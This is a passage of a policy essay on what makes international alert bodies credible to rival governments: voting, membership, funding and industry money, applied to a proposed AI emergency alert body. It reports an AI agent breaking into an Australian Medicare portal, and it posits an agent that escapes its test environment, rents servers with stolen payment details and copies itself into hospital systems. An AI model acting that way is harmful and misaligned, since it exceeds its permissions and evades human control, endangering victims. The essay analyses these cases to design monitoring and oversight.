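Outsiders can learn about the evidence from a vote only if members would have voted differently on different evidence. If 20 allies of the accuser would have voted yes regardless, their votes should not change a neutral government's opinion. Votes that don't follow alliances are more informative. Russia's and China's votes against Iran between 2006 and 2012 were better evidence of a real problem than another American ally's vote would have been.

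A vote along alliance lines can damage trust in a secretariat's findings. Many governments have nobody who can assess a laboratory report on uranium particles, so they judge it by the vote. A narrow result makes them doubt the facts, even if members mostly disagreed about what to do next. And because the IAEA's Board can request a report and then vote on it, an accused state can claim that the staff wrote what the majority ordered.

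An organisation can limit the damage by publishing the staff's findings first and letting the board vote only on the response. The OPCW works roughly this way in Syria, where members decide only on penalties. That did not satisfy Russia, but it let the 34 members that abstained on suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021 avoid punishing Syria without disputing the staff's findings.

### Everyone, or only the like-minded?

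Nearly every country belongs to WHO and the OPCW. An accused member state has accepted the organization's rules and helped choose its head, so it is harder for that state to dismiss a finding as an enemy's opinion. Membership can also give inspectors access, as it did when Syria joined the OPCW in 2013. But each added member is also a government that can obstruct. The test-ban treaty is an extreme case, because any one of 44 named states can keep it from taking effect.

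A group of like-minded governments can agree faster and set stricter standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has about 40 members and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Most listed countries are not members and had no vote on the standards. The task force has also listed several of its own members, including Argentina, Turkey and South Africa, which is some evidence against favouritism. Listed countries often tighten their laws, but even those that think the list is unfair have a strong reason to do so, because foreign banks become wary of them.

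Emergency alerts rarely carry such a penalty, so they depend more on being believed. An outside government would probably treat ten close allies as little more than one source, as China might have done when Britain confirmed the American warning about cryptography. A club of allies is therefore good at warning its own members quickly but bad at convincing the state that the warning is about. Universal membership seems better for an alert body if the staff can issue alerts without a vote, because members then have fewer chances to obstruct them. Members can still obstruct the body's work when they set its budget or choose its head.

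### Dues and donations

Assessed contributions are compulsory dues. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* describes paying them as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins. A formula based mainly on national income sets each member's share. Governments, foundations and companies can also make voluntary contributions. Donors can let the organisation decide how to spend this money or earmark it for a particular disease, country or project.

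WHO had revenue of $3.1 billion in 2025, 83% of it from voluntary contributions (Think Global Health, 2026). Donors earmarked 92% of the voluntary money that went to its programme budget. The Director-General may therefore have billions of dollars but be unable to spend them on more staff to watch for outbreaks.

The IAEA relies more on dues. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) lists about €439 million in dues for 2026, of which about €172 million is for safeguards. The United States, the largest payer, has a base rate of 25%, compared with 22% at the UN. The United States and China together account for 45% of the agency's budget, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an APLN article by two former Australian officials.

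Compulsory dues are steadier than donations only if members pay them. In May 2026, members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of the previous year's dues (EU, 2026). A month later, Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

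### WHO's plan to rely more on dues

In 2022, WHO's members agreed to raise dues to half of its core budget by 2030–31, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*. Dues had covered 16% of the 2020–21 budget. Members have since approved two increases of 20% each, the second despite resistance from China, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

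The draft figures in WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) imply that members other than the United States owe about $1.07 billion for 2026 and 2027, roughly a quarter of the $4.2 billion core budget. The share has risen partly because the budget shrank. The same dues would have covered only a fifth of the $5.3 billion that WHO originally planned to spend. If the core budget stayed at $4.2 billion, two more 20% increases in dues would bring the share to about 37%, still well short of half. Members are due to decide on the next increase in May 2027.

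### What the American departure cost

WHO planned a smaller budget without the American share of the dues, which was 22%, instead of asking its other members to cover it. The second 20% increase in members' dues made up for about 70% of that loss, but the United States had also been giving between $105 million and $694 million a year voluntarily. Swissinfo puts the immediate gap at roughly $600 million up to the end of 2025. Other donors have not filled it. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back*, reports that Germany is also reducing its spending on global health.

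*WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 people had left WHO's staff by 13 March 2026, 1,232 of them because WHO had abolished their posts. In May, while Ebola was spreading in Congo, WHO's emergency reserve, which pays for the first response to an outbreak, had less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. Maria Van Kerkhove called the reserve "dangerously low". Cuts like these can make a secretariat look biased, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether an alert came late for political reasons or because too few people were available to check the reports.

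WHO's main penalty for non-payment is to suspend the vote of any member that owes two full years' dues. This works on states that want to keep voting. In May 2026 Iran paid enough to keep its vote, while members agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). WHO does not recognise the American withdrawal until the United States pays, but a government that says it has already left has little reason to care about its vote. The nine members already under suspension included Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. The rule therefore falls hardest on poor countries at war and has little effect on a rich country that refuses to pay.

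### Do large funders get their way?

Most research on this question concerns aid and loans. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker compared the aid countries received before, during and after two-year terms in the Council's ten rotating seats. During a term, American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8%. The UN increase seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which depends entirely on voluntary money and over which the United States has long had great influence. Because the extra aid began and ended with the seat, greater poverty is unlikely to explain it.

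Governments sometimes ask for favours directly. A former head of the UN Development Programme recalls in Brookings' *The case for international civil servants* that he received requests, often from superpowers, that clearly violated Article 100 of the UN Charter. He spent a lot of time trying to avoid them, but in his overall experience, staff could and did follow the rule.

A secretariat may also favour a funder without being asked. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2021), in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, model a secretariat that wants its members to approve as many projects as possible and dislikes being overruled. Its largest funder wants some projects for political reasons. The secretariat recommends a few of these projects that it would otherwise reject, and the other members accept this because the funder's money also pays for projects they want. In this model, staff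 with greater expertise are less biased, because members follow their advice more often and the funder's votes matter less. However, the funder may leave if it can no longer get favours.

The model is a theory about development projects, with no supporting data. Applied to alerts, it would predict that staff soften a report about a large funder or delay one about the funder's ally. This bias is very hard to detect because it involves no instruction that could leak and no breach of Article 100.

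Iraq and COVID-19 suggest that funders have less control over findings than over aid. The United States was the IAEA's largest payer in 2003, when ElBaradei contradicted it about Iraq's nuclear programme. The United States had also long been WHO's largest funder when, in 2020, it accused WHO of favouring China, which had given far less. UNMOVIC, which ran on Iraqi oil money and needed no donor, could not persuade the United States either. These few cases count against the idea that whoever pays the most decides what inspectors find, but they cannot show how many reports staff quietly softened.

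### What earmarking changes

Donors who earmark money influence which work gets done. David Stuckler and colleagues (2008) found in *The Lancet* that WHO had allocated 87% of its 2006–07 budget to infectious diseases and 12% to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which cause most of the world's deaths. The imbalance was greater in voluntary money than in dues. WHO's spending therefore reflected donors' priorities more than the world's main causes of death, though this does not prove that donors made WHO less useful as a source of alerts, since infectious diseases are the ones that cross borders.

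Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg (2023) studied 7,571 development projects from 1990 to 2020 and found that earmarked funding reduced both performance and cost-effectiveness. They attribute this to the extra reporting that donors demand. If an alert body let a government pay for the monitoring of its rival but not of itself, its alerts could also be one-sided, even if the staff applied the same standard to all the evidence they had.

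### Late payments and suspicion

GZERO Media reports that the United States has repeatedly withheld UN payments as leverage. The two Australian former officials call the late payments to the IAEA "bullying behaviour" by the United States and China, and warn that voluntary funding could give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. But the United States and China disagree about Iran, so if they are using late payments to influence that dispute, they are seeking opposite outcomes.

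The arrears at the OPCW look even less like pressure for a particular finding, because its findings on Syria suited Washington. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that the State Department had itself said the two agencies advanced American national security. Rivals can still use the arrears to criticise Washington. Press TV's *Araghchi* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister accused the United States of crippling the OPCW. Iran had opposed both the OPCW's power to name culprits and the budget that paid for it, so its concern was partly opportunistic.

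The American departure from WHO has made it easier to believe that WHO serves China. China's share of the dues was about 15% in 2025. A new UN formula raised it to 20%, and without the United States it is about 26% of what WHO now expects to collect. American critics can cite that figure, even though the United States helped bring it about. But WHO depends on China for a much smaller share of its total revenue. China's dues for 2026 are about $138 million, less than 5% of WHO's total revenue in 2025, and its voluntary donations were still low that year, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

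### A budget of 100

Take an organisation with 50 members and an annual budget of 100. One state pays 25, and the other 49 pay 75 between them. If the large payer leaves, the organisation must cut its spending by a quarter or ask everyone else to pay a third more. Different rules would change what it stands to lose:

| Arrangement | Annual loss if the state leaves | Increase in the others' dues to restore the budget |
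|---|---|---|
| Present dues | 25 | 33% |
| Equal dues | 2 | 2% |
| No member pays more than 10% | 10 | 11% |
| Present dues and a reserve of 200 | 25 | None for eight years |

Equal dues protect a secretariat's impartiality best, but they are very unfair to poor members. If WHO had divided its 2026 dues equally among its 194 members, each would have owed about $3.6 million, including Kiribati, whose actual bill is $6,890.

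A 10% cap is more realistic, though the other members would have to pay for it in advance. Their dues would rise by 20%, from 75 to 90, while the large payer was still a member. If it then left, they would pay 100, the same as without the cap. In return, its departure would be a smaller shock, and its threat to leave would be less powerful.

If the yearly budget is 100 and 25 of it goes unpaid, a reserve worth two years' spending would cover the gap for eight years. Filling that reserve would take 20 years if members paid an extra 10 a year. Real reserves are much smaller, and late payments drain them. The IAEA's members have discussed enlarging the fund that carries it through such delays, and EU governments linked that discussion to repeated cash shortages.

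If no state may provide more than 10% of the budget, a reserve of half the annual budget would replace a departing state's money for at least five years, longer than many governments stay in office. But withholding money is also one of the few ways members can discipline a biased secretariat. Members who give up some of that power would reasonably want another way to get their complaints heard.

### Money from industry

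Companies can have an interest in whether an alert is issued. Companies that sell a remedy gain from a false alarm, and critics suspected this had happened when governments bought vaccines for the mild swine flu of 2009. A company whose products cause the danger benefits if no alert is issued.

WHO raised $170 million at a pledging event in May 2025, and a third of it came from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2025). The foundation controls the drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. That September, WHO added the active ingredient of both drugs to its list of essential medicines for some patients with diabetes, and in December it conditionally recommended this type of drug for obesity. Clinical trials gave WHO good medical reasons for both decisions, and nobody has shown that the money affected them, but the timing alone is enough to raise suspicion.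 The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, similarly suspects that a WHO project on loneliness reflects the technology industry's interests, because the project promotes digital tools.

Refusing all industry money would be simplest, but it would leave more of the bill to governments that already pay late. Compulsory fees are safer than donations because a company that dislikes a decision cannot respond by withholding them. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, gets most of its income from such fees, though critics still worry that it depends on the industry as a whole.

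## What an AI alert body would need for rivals to believe it

A secretariat that warned of AI emergencies would depend on a handful of companies for its evidence. Most of them are American or Chinese, and they keep that evidence secret for commercial and military reasons. In earlier emergencies, other states usually had some evidence of their own. Thailand found COVID-19 patients, and seismometers abroad recorded North Korea's nuclear tests. But other states would have no such evidence of a dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model until somebody used the ability or the model acted outside the company. An alert that describes the ability can also help rivals copy it, because they learn what to try to build.

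### Evidence that only a company can see

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

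Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of those developers are Chinese, so the Chinese government, which has the most reason to doubt the conclusion, is also among those from which Anthropic had the most reason to withhold evidence. METR did keep the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a suspicious reader at least knows what is missing.

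METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even people who have seen the same private data may therefore disagree about whether a warning is due.

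No agreed method exists for setting such a threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but a general-purpose AI system works in settings that nobody specified in advance. To treat every state alike, an AI alert body would have to write down its threshold before its first case and admit that the choice was partly a judgement.

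### A breach that Australia heard about in September

AI that acts outside its company leaves evidence, but the victim may not notice. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine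 days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the UN General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

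Australia could check what had happened on its own servers, but not what instructions the agent had received or what it had done in other countries, because OpenAI held those records. Australia is also a close American ally. A rival government would have had more reason to suspect a deliberate attack, and an American company might have been slower to write to it.

Fixed deadlines would shorten such delays. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Reporting an incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. A five-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired more than three weeks before OpenAI's email. But the code governs reports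 to European regulators, not to a foreign government whose servers an agent has entered. A reporting deadline also doesn't ensure that the government reads the report promptly. Australia lost another nine days after OpenAI's four-week delay.

### Proposals for watching advanced AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would start with allies and grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes, which at the time covered ten countries and the EU but not China. The agency would first test models, then develop safeguards through international AI summits, monitor whether governments complied, and eventually pilot data centre inspections. A companion agreement would give governments a strong reason to join, because only states that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips.

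That incentive is a problem for a body that needs Beijing's trust. Belfield bases it on existing export controls, which the United States already uses to keep advanced chips out of China. If the agency refused to certify China, Chinese officials would see the same policy under an international name. Belfield also explores a US-led project in which allies would develop frontier AI together. If the same governments founded the agency and ran the leading project, outsiders could reasonably doubt that the agency would issue an alert about that project.

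In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead propose a treaty whose Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate verification, but each of the two powers could also verify compliance independently, so neither would have to rely on that body alone. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

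This draft addresses the distrust between Washington and Beijing, but it does less for other countries, which might suspect the two council members of agreeing to keep quiet about each other. If both had to approve an alert, either could block one about its own companies, as each bloc could have done under Khrushchev's troika.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring body that would be independent of developers and of any single country. It would take no money from the industry, and philanthropists could fund it at first. It would also avoid asking companies or spy agencies for permission. After 14 expert interviews, Bollinger and colleagues listed twelve traces that an AI system outside human control might leave, and prioritized three ways of looking for them. Monitors could collect conversations that users post online, search internet address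 records for systems that copy themselves or make unexpected connections, and compare what a system tells its operators with what it does.

Evidence from public sources is especially valuable because a rival can collect it again. But Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence cannot by itself reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody has tested the methods on a confirmed case. Traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models is the best single place to look, but those companies hold the fullest records. The method would also reveal more about countries where people post freely. A monitor might issue more alerts about American systems for that reason alone, and Washington would probably call the monitor biased.

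The least demanding proposal for governments comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Its November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, whose three leaders include a Cambridge researcher, rated 24 countries on how well prepared they were. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for telling other countries about risks and practising a joint response. The report recommends common forms for reporting incidents, specialist contacts in each country, and agreed deadlines for responding. It proposes no new agency and no rules on staff or funding, and it calls for different national systems to coexist. China could easily accept all of this, and perhaps the United States could too, but each government would still be the main source of information about its own companies. The report also leaves out military uses of AI, which rivals fear most.

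*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a cross-border network to monitor AI, modeled on the IAEA and the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists. The IPCC assesses published research, while the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Governments could all endorse "monitoring" and later find that some had meant reviewing research and others had meant inspections.

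### Design choices and what they cost

An alert body could put at least one American and one Chinese specialist on every assessment, wherever the developer is based. Each government would then know that one of its own citizens had seen the evidence. This would risk theft, because a good researcher can remember a new training method after one meeting. Specialists could read the evidence on the company's premises and take no copies, though many companies would still refuse unless their governments compelled them. Neither specialist should be able to block a finding. If one of them disagreed, the body could publish the objection with its answer, as the OPCW should have done with Henderson's assessment of Douma.

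UNMOVIC accepted intelligence from governments and gave none back. The same rule would encourage companies and spy agencies to share what they knew about AI with an alert body, but it would need an exception for attacks in progress, because a government whose hospitals are under attack from an AI agent has to know which weakness the agent is using. Services Australia learned of the flaw in its portal only because OpenAI described it. The body would have to release such details to every member at the same time, so that nobody got a head start. Criminals might also get them, and a company that saw its secrets in an alert would share less the next time.

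The head of the secretariat should be able to issue an alert without a board vote, because a vote takes time and each government would try to protect its own companies. But a mistaken alert could cut a company's value by billions of dollars in an afternoon, and a single official would be blamed. The secretariat would catch some mistakes if it gave the developer and its government six hours to reply and published the reply with the alert. The board could keep the power to withdraw an alert by a three-quarters majority. Even with these limits, the United States might not join, since it rejected much weaker health regulations as a threat to its sovereignty.

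No member should pay more than about 10% of the budget, but a cap on dues would miss other kinds of support. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models, which it needed mostly for analysing data. An alert body would also need computing power and access to models, and could get them most easily from the companies it watched. It could pay for everything it used, but it would then need a bigger budget. Staff would also be expensive. If following one company takes as many people as METR used, following ten would take 25, and assigning specialists in pairs could double that. The companies can offer the same people several times a UN salary.

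Opening the evidence to all members, as the CTBTO does, is harder when a company's records may contain instructions for recreating the danger behind the alert. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. Everyone might learn what happened, which tests the assessors ran and what they held back. Experts from member governments could read more in a secure room, but the most dangerous details would have to stay with the assessors, because a secret shared with nearly two hundred governments will not last. The body could still publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. When it released the files years later, members could confirm that nobody had altered them in the meantime, though not that they had been accurate to begin with.

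The first alert could also leave out who was to blame. Blame for an AI incident depends on separate findings about which model acted, who was running it, and whether anyone intended the result. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was running its own model, but by the company's account nobody had told it to break in. The body could name the model as soon as it was sure, since defenders may need to block it, and report on intent later. A guilty government could use the delay to destroy evidence. The delay would also leave an innocent government under suspicion, because so few companies can build such models that journalists would soon guess who was involved.

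A published record of false alarms and misses would let a suspicious government count false alarms instead of guessing their rate. The rival in the earlier example would act on an alert if it thought the rate was below about 5.5%. If the body examined 53 harmless events without a false alarm, the rival could rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. At one event a week, that would take about a year. The rival would also have to accept the body's judgement of which events were harmless, which may be harder. If a company shuts down a dangerous model because of an alert, no harm follows and the alert looks false. Misses are found only if someone looks for them, as OpenAI did when it reviewed its old runs. An outside panel with members from both rivals could do this every year, though it would give critics a list of the staff's failures.

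### The same incident in two countries

Suppose an agent in training at an American company gets out of its test environment, rents servers with stolen payment details and runs copies of itself on them. Over two days the copies break into hospital booking systems in six countries, including the United States and China. The company tells Washington and the alert body, and insists that it was an accident. Now suppose that the company is Chinese and everything else is the same. The other government could check some of the story for itself:

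| Claim | American developer: what China could check | Chinese developer: what the United States could check |
|---|---|---|
| The break-ins happened | Its own hospitals' records | Its own hospitals' records, and those of American cloud companies that rented out servers |
| The agent came from this company | Very little without the company's records | Very little, unless the company had published a related model |
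| It was an accident | Whether the choice of victims fits an accident | Whether the choice of victims fits an accident |
| Every copy has stopped | Only on servers in China | Only on servers that American companies run |

If the company is American, China could confirm the break-ins within days but would find it much harder to judge whether they were an accident. An agent that hit American hospitals as badly as Chinese ones was probably not a weapon aimed at China, although a careful attacker might include victims at home as cover. For further evidence, Beijing would depend on the Chinese specialist in the assessment team. Washington would have to let that person examine records from an unreleased American model. If it refused, the claim of an accident would rest largely on the company's word.

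If the company is Chinese, it would probably tell its own government first, and officials there might want to investigate before telling others, as they did in Wuhan. The alert body might hear of the break-ins from foreign hospitals or American intelligence. Washington could check more than Beijing could in the first version, because American companies run much of the world's cloud computing and American courts can order them to hand over records. Several leading Chinese companies also publish models for anyone to download, so American experts might be able to reproduce the behaviour in a related model. The United States would worry more that the body had known earlier and waited for Beijing's permission to speak.

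A rule can treat rival countries identically on paper and still favour one of them. If the body needed the developer's records before issuing an alert, it would warn late about whichever company or government was more secretive. It would do better to rely on evidence from victims, for example by issuing an alert once hospitals in two countries confirmed matching break-ins. If a government then turned the assessors away, the body could record the refusal in the alert without treating it as proof of guilt.

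Victims' evidence does not help with the kind of danger METR was studying, which develops inside a company before anything happens outside it. Whichever country the company was in, the other government could check almost nothing about such an alert.

### Alternatives to a neutral secretariat

A direct line between Washington and Beijing could carry a warning in minutes and keep it confidential. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two governments also exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on what their unreleased AI can do. Each could then judge whether the other was close to something catastrophic. If one side might mistake an accident for an attack, a telephone call is probably a better first step than a secretariat's alert, as long as the other side answers. But the two governments would have no duty to tell the other four countries whose hospitals the agent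 had entered. Australia's experience is also a reason not to expect too much from conversations between leaders.

With technical verification, a rival would have to trust fewer people. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. The auditor doesn't learn what the chips are computing, but a late answer may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. If a data centre had secretly diverted 5% of its chips, challenging 100 chips at random would have a 99.4% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip. The World Internet Conference also suggests exploring checks built into hardware, so the idea has some support in both countries.

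However, the method works only on chips that the auditor knows about, and the rival has to trust the chips themselves, most of which, at the advanced end, are designed by American companies. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied. Checks on chips also measure how much computing is done, not what the finished model will do. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, and faster AI research makes such algorithms more likely.

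Paired national bodies are a more serious alternative to a neutral secretariat. Argentina and Brazil, for example, already inspect each other's nuclear sites. If an American institute and a Chinese one both confirmed that a Chinese company had lost control of an AI agent, few governments would doubt it.

Suppose a third government initially puts the chance of a real emergency at 10%. It expects the American institute to confirm 80% of real emergencies and 20% of false alarms, and the Chinese institute, under pressure from home, to confirm only 30% and 1%. If both confirm independently, the third government should be 93% sure. An alert from a neutral secretariat that reports 80% of real emergencies and 4% of false alarms would make it only 69% sure.

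Pairing the two institutes would make each alert more convincing, but they would jointly confirm only 24 of every 100 real emergencies, while the secretariat would issue alerts about 80. The secretariat could instead issue the alert on its own authority, and each national institute would then publish whether it agreed. If the Chinese institute reached its view independently, its agreement would raise the third government's belief from 69% to more than 98%, while its failure to agree would lower that belief only to about 61%.
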